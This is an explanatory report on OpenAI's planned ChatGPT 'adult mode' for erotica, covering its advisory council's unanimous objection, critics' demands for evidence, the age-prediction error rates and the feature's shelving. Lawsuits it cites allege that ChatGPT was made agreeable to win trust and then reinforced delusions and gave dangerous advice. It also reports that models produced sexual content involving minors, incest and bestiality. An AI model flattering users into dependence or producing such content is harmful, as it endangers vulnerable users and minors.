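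The child-safety specialists who spoke to Engadget about the launch asked for evidence and did not discuss the council. Torney wanted to know how often age prediction mistakes a teenager for an adult, and an adult for a teenager. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, complained that there was "no accountability mechanism" and wanted figures on how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each one. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds to this list the number of families who have linked their accounts and the share of alerts that never go out. All the specialists wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended the product to families.

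Even a member of OpenAI's board favors this kind of test. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

OpenAI has answered some of these requests. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before OpenAI notifies a parent, and that the company aims to send the notice within an hour. OpenAI has also begun publishing under-18 safety results in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a model. These results cover how models respond to difficult prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, but not how many teenagers end up in the adult version or how many alerts arrive too late.

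## Did the plan to allow erotica undercut the council?

Three months after OpenAI announced the council, its members objected to adult mode, a planned ChatGPT setting that would let users whom OpenAI judged to be adults have erotic text conversations. The trouble had started on the day of the announcement.

### Altman's post

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman wrote on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. The post, quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*, also promised "erotica for verified adults", which OpenAI planned to launch in December. Altman said that month's new version of ChatGPT would also act more like a friend if the user wanted.

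The plan understandably looked contradictory. OpenAI had just asked eight experts to help define healthy interactions with AI, yet its chief executive was writing as if the company had already dealt with the worst of the problem. Erotic conversation with a friendlier, more human-like chatbot also carried an obvious risk of emotional dependency, and OpenAI had admitted in August that its model sometimes failed to recognize signs of such dependency.

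OpenAI said it would ask the new council how erotica might affect users' well-being, according to a New York Times passage reproduced in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. But Altman had already promised the feature in public. If the members thought it was a bad idea, they would have to persuade OpenAI to break a promise, which is much harder than persuading a company to drop a plan it hasn't announced.

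Poor coordination explains the clash between the council's debut and the erotica announcement better than a public-relations plan to soften the news does. According to The Wall Street Journal's reporting, as summarized by The Decoder, Altman had not warned employees about his post, and it caused frustration inside the company because OpenAI had introduced the council hours earlier. This explanation is not very reassuring, because it means Altman announced a product with clear mental-health risks before much of the staff knew it was coming.

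### The reaction, and Altman's defense

The investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, were among the first to object to the plan. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT. He also worried about young adults, whom no age check would protect, because "we just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be".

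Others thought the motive was money. An expert on dating chatbots argued that ChatGPT's subscriptions were not earning much and that erotic content would bring in quick money (O'Brien, 2025, *Dating chatbot expert*). OpenAI was worried about growth. Some users had complained that GPT-5, the safer model it released in August, felt colder. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and pointed staff to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

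On a podcast in August, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not been distracted by things that would raise revenue but conflict with its long-term goals, and gave a "sex bot avatar" as an example. The plan to allow erotica departed from that position but did not completely reverse it, since letting ChatGPT write erotica is different from offering an animated sexual companion. His remark does show that he understood the temptation to put revenue ahead of those goals.

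*Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Altman's reply to the critics. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults may watch but children may not. He described giving people a lot of freedom in how they use AI as part of the company's mission. He added that OpenAI would still refuse content that harms others, protect younger users, and respond appropriately to people in a mental-health crisis, without being paternalistic towards everyone else.

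This is a reasonable defense of adults' right to read and write erotica, and many adults would use such a feature without being harmed. The film comparison is weaker, because a film does not answer the viewer, adapt to them, or act like their friend. Most of the serious criticism was about the relationship a user might form with the chatbot rather than the explicit material itself.

### Adler's demand for evidence

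Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who led its product-safety team in 2021, made that criticism in a New York Times column in late October. Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* gives the column's title as "I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica.'" DT Next reprinted the column as *Moral hazard*.

In spring 2021, Adler's team found that a customer's text-based role-playing game was using OpenAI's technology to produce sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. Users started some of these fantasies, and the AI started others. In one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler says the team worried mainly about how intensely users became emotionally attached to chatbots, and that it lacked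 the tools to manage erotic use safely.

Adler therefore wanted to know what had changed. He argued that if OpenAI had reduced the mental-health risks, it should prove it, ideally by publishing regular reports, perhaps every quarter. The company had just released estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, but it gave no earlier figures, so outsiders could not tell whether the problem was easing.

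OpenAI did have some evidence of progress. Its clinicians had found fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that a lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

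That exception matters a great deal here because dependence is a more relevant risk for erotica than a crisis is. Altman had a decent case that ChatGPT had become better at handling a crisis, but a much weaker one that it had become better at handling dependence. The same lab and OpenAI had earlier surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so the finding does not prove that the chatbot harmed them. But it was a good reason to be careful about a feature likely to keep some of them talking for longer.

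### The January meeting

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported what happened when OpenAI took the plan to its council. The account rests on unnamed sources.

OpenAI briefed the members on adult mode in January and told them it intended to go ahead. They objected unanimously, arguing that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use it. One member, pointing to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". TechCrunch's account, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT’s Erotic Mode* (2026), describes the meeting as heated.

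The Decoder's statement that the council "voted" against the plan probably makes the meeting sound too formal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning, and OpenAI has never mentioned a voting procedure. An earlier Journal story, covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, reported that the council had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release. That is consistent with the later story, but both come from the Journal and may share sources. In the replies relayed by Engadget and Tangermann, OpenAI addresses age prediction, timing and the design of the feature, and does not dispute that the members objected.

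The "suicide coach" remark came from one person, whom nobody has publicly identified. It complicates the complaint about missing expertise, because the council raised the danger of suicide in stark terms even without a suicide-prevention specialist.

According to the Journal, some employees had similar worries and warned about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users replacing real social and romantic relationships with the chatbot. OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman compared the result to "smut rather than pornography" and said ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. The ban on images would have prevented some of the worst abuses, such as fake nudes of real people, but it would have done little about dependence, because people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

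In early January, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed adult mode. OpenAI reportedly told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised" while working there. No public evidence settles the dispute, so it would be unfair to present the dismissal as punishment for dissent.

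### How many minors might have got in?

The members' second objection can be checked against some numbers. The Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives the size of the problem:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

So the system could have wrongly classed up to 12 million minors as adults. Fewer would have reached adult mode, because many would never have looked for it, and Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI would probably have required users to verify that they were over 18. The error rate also described the system at only one stage of its development. But if one in ten of those 12 million had got through, 1.2 million minors would have had access to erotic chats.

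OpenAI replied that its system performed in line with industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Even if both claims are true, an error rate that is normal for the industry can be too high for a product with 100 million young users.

The Financial Times later gave an error rate of more than 10%. This is hard to compare with the earlier 12%, because summaries of the newspaper's report don't show which mistakes the figure counts. If it covers all users, many of the errors could be adults wrongly placed in the teenage version, which would annoy them but wouldn't expose children to erotica.

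OpenAI's promise to treat users as teenagers when their age is in doubt would let fewer minors through but shut out more adults. Adult mode would have made this a bigger problem, since those adults would be missing something they wanted and perhaps paid for.

### From delay to shelving

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed adult mode again in early March. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults. According to Tangermann's summary of the Journal report, OpenAI was hoping in mid-March to launch the feature in about a month.

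On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company confirmed that adult mode was "on hold" without a release date. It wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, the company said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject.

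This was close to what Adler had argued five months earlier, and emotional attachment had been the council's first objection. According to reporting on why OpenAI changed course, though, the advisers played a smaller part than these similarities suggest.

### Who or what stopped adult mode?

Business Today and Engadget, both summarizing the Financial Times, attribute the decision to concerns among employees and investors and do not mention the council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers' objections, but its account of them appears to draw on the January meeting, and it suggests that investors may have been decisive.

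Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They had also just watched a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, get into serious trouble. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated illegal sexual images of children, and that users could still make sexualized images of people without their consent after xAI tried to fix it. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing and already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

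Staff objections probably mattered too. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to their decision to leave and that AI should not replace friends or family.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found that getting them to produce it reliably was harder than expected. When the engineers used training data that included such content, the models also produced scenarios involving incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Adler's team had a similar problem in 2021.

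Finally, OpenAI was cutting back on what it called "side quests". In the same week, it announced that it was closing its video app, Sora, and it wanted to focus on coding assistants and a combined "super app". Adult mode would have been an easy project to cut even without moral objections.

By mid-March, OpenAI had known about the council's opposition for around two months, and it also knew about the staff's worries and the errors in age prediction, but it still planned to launch. It changed its mind about ten days later, when it was also cutting other products. This timing suggests that investors and new priorities led to the decision, after technical trouble had delayed the launch long enough for them to matter. This is only an inference, because OpenAI had reportedly been debating for some time whether to scrap the feature. The council may have helped the employees who wanted to stop it,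 by letting them say that every outside expert agreed with them, but there is no public evidence for or against this.

### Free to object, but to whom?

At the January meeting, the council members told OpenAI that adult mode was a mistake, even though they knew that the company wanted it and that Altman had publicly promised it. This is evidence against the claim that OpenAI simply picked experts who would approve of its plans, though money or access may influence advisers in subtler ways.

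Council members objected to the plan in a meeting, but none is known to have criticized it publicly on the council's behalf. The public learned of the objection about two months later from unnamed sources. Members may have preferred to argue in private, or confidentiality terms may have prevented them from speaking. Nothing connects the meeting to the later removal of two members' names from OpenAI's list.

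The council had little power over the decision. OpenAI consulted its members after Altman's announcement and told them that it would proceed, and their unanimous opposition did not immediately change that. Their advice was nonbinding, but an advisory group can hardly send a clearer signal than unanimous opposition on a subject squarely within its expertise. If that did not make OpenAI pause in January, the council would presumably have even less influence over a popular and profitable feature.

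### Has the plan come back?

OpenAI does not appear to have revived adult mode. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. OpenAI has not ruled out releasing the feature, and its promise of long-term research means it could try again.

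By then state governments were also suing the company. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", according to PBS. Uthmeier's statement does not identify the warnings. On 14 October 2026, exactly a year after OpenAI announced the council, eight more states sued. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice.

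It is unclear whether any of the states' complaints cites the council's warning. Since adult mode never launched, the warning could not show that the feature hurt anyone, but it might interest a lawyer trying to prove that OpenAI knew its users could become dangerously attached to ChatGPT. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company's reply to the eight states, in which it said it would "continue to work with experts to inform our work". A state that knew about the January meeting could reasonably ask how OpenAI responds when the experts tell it to stop.
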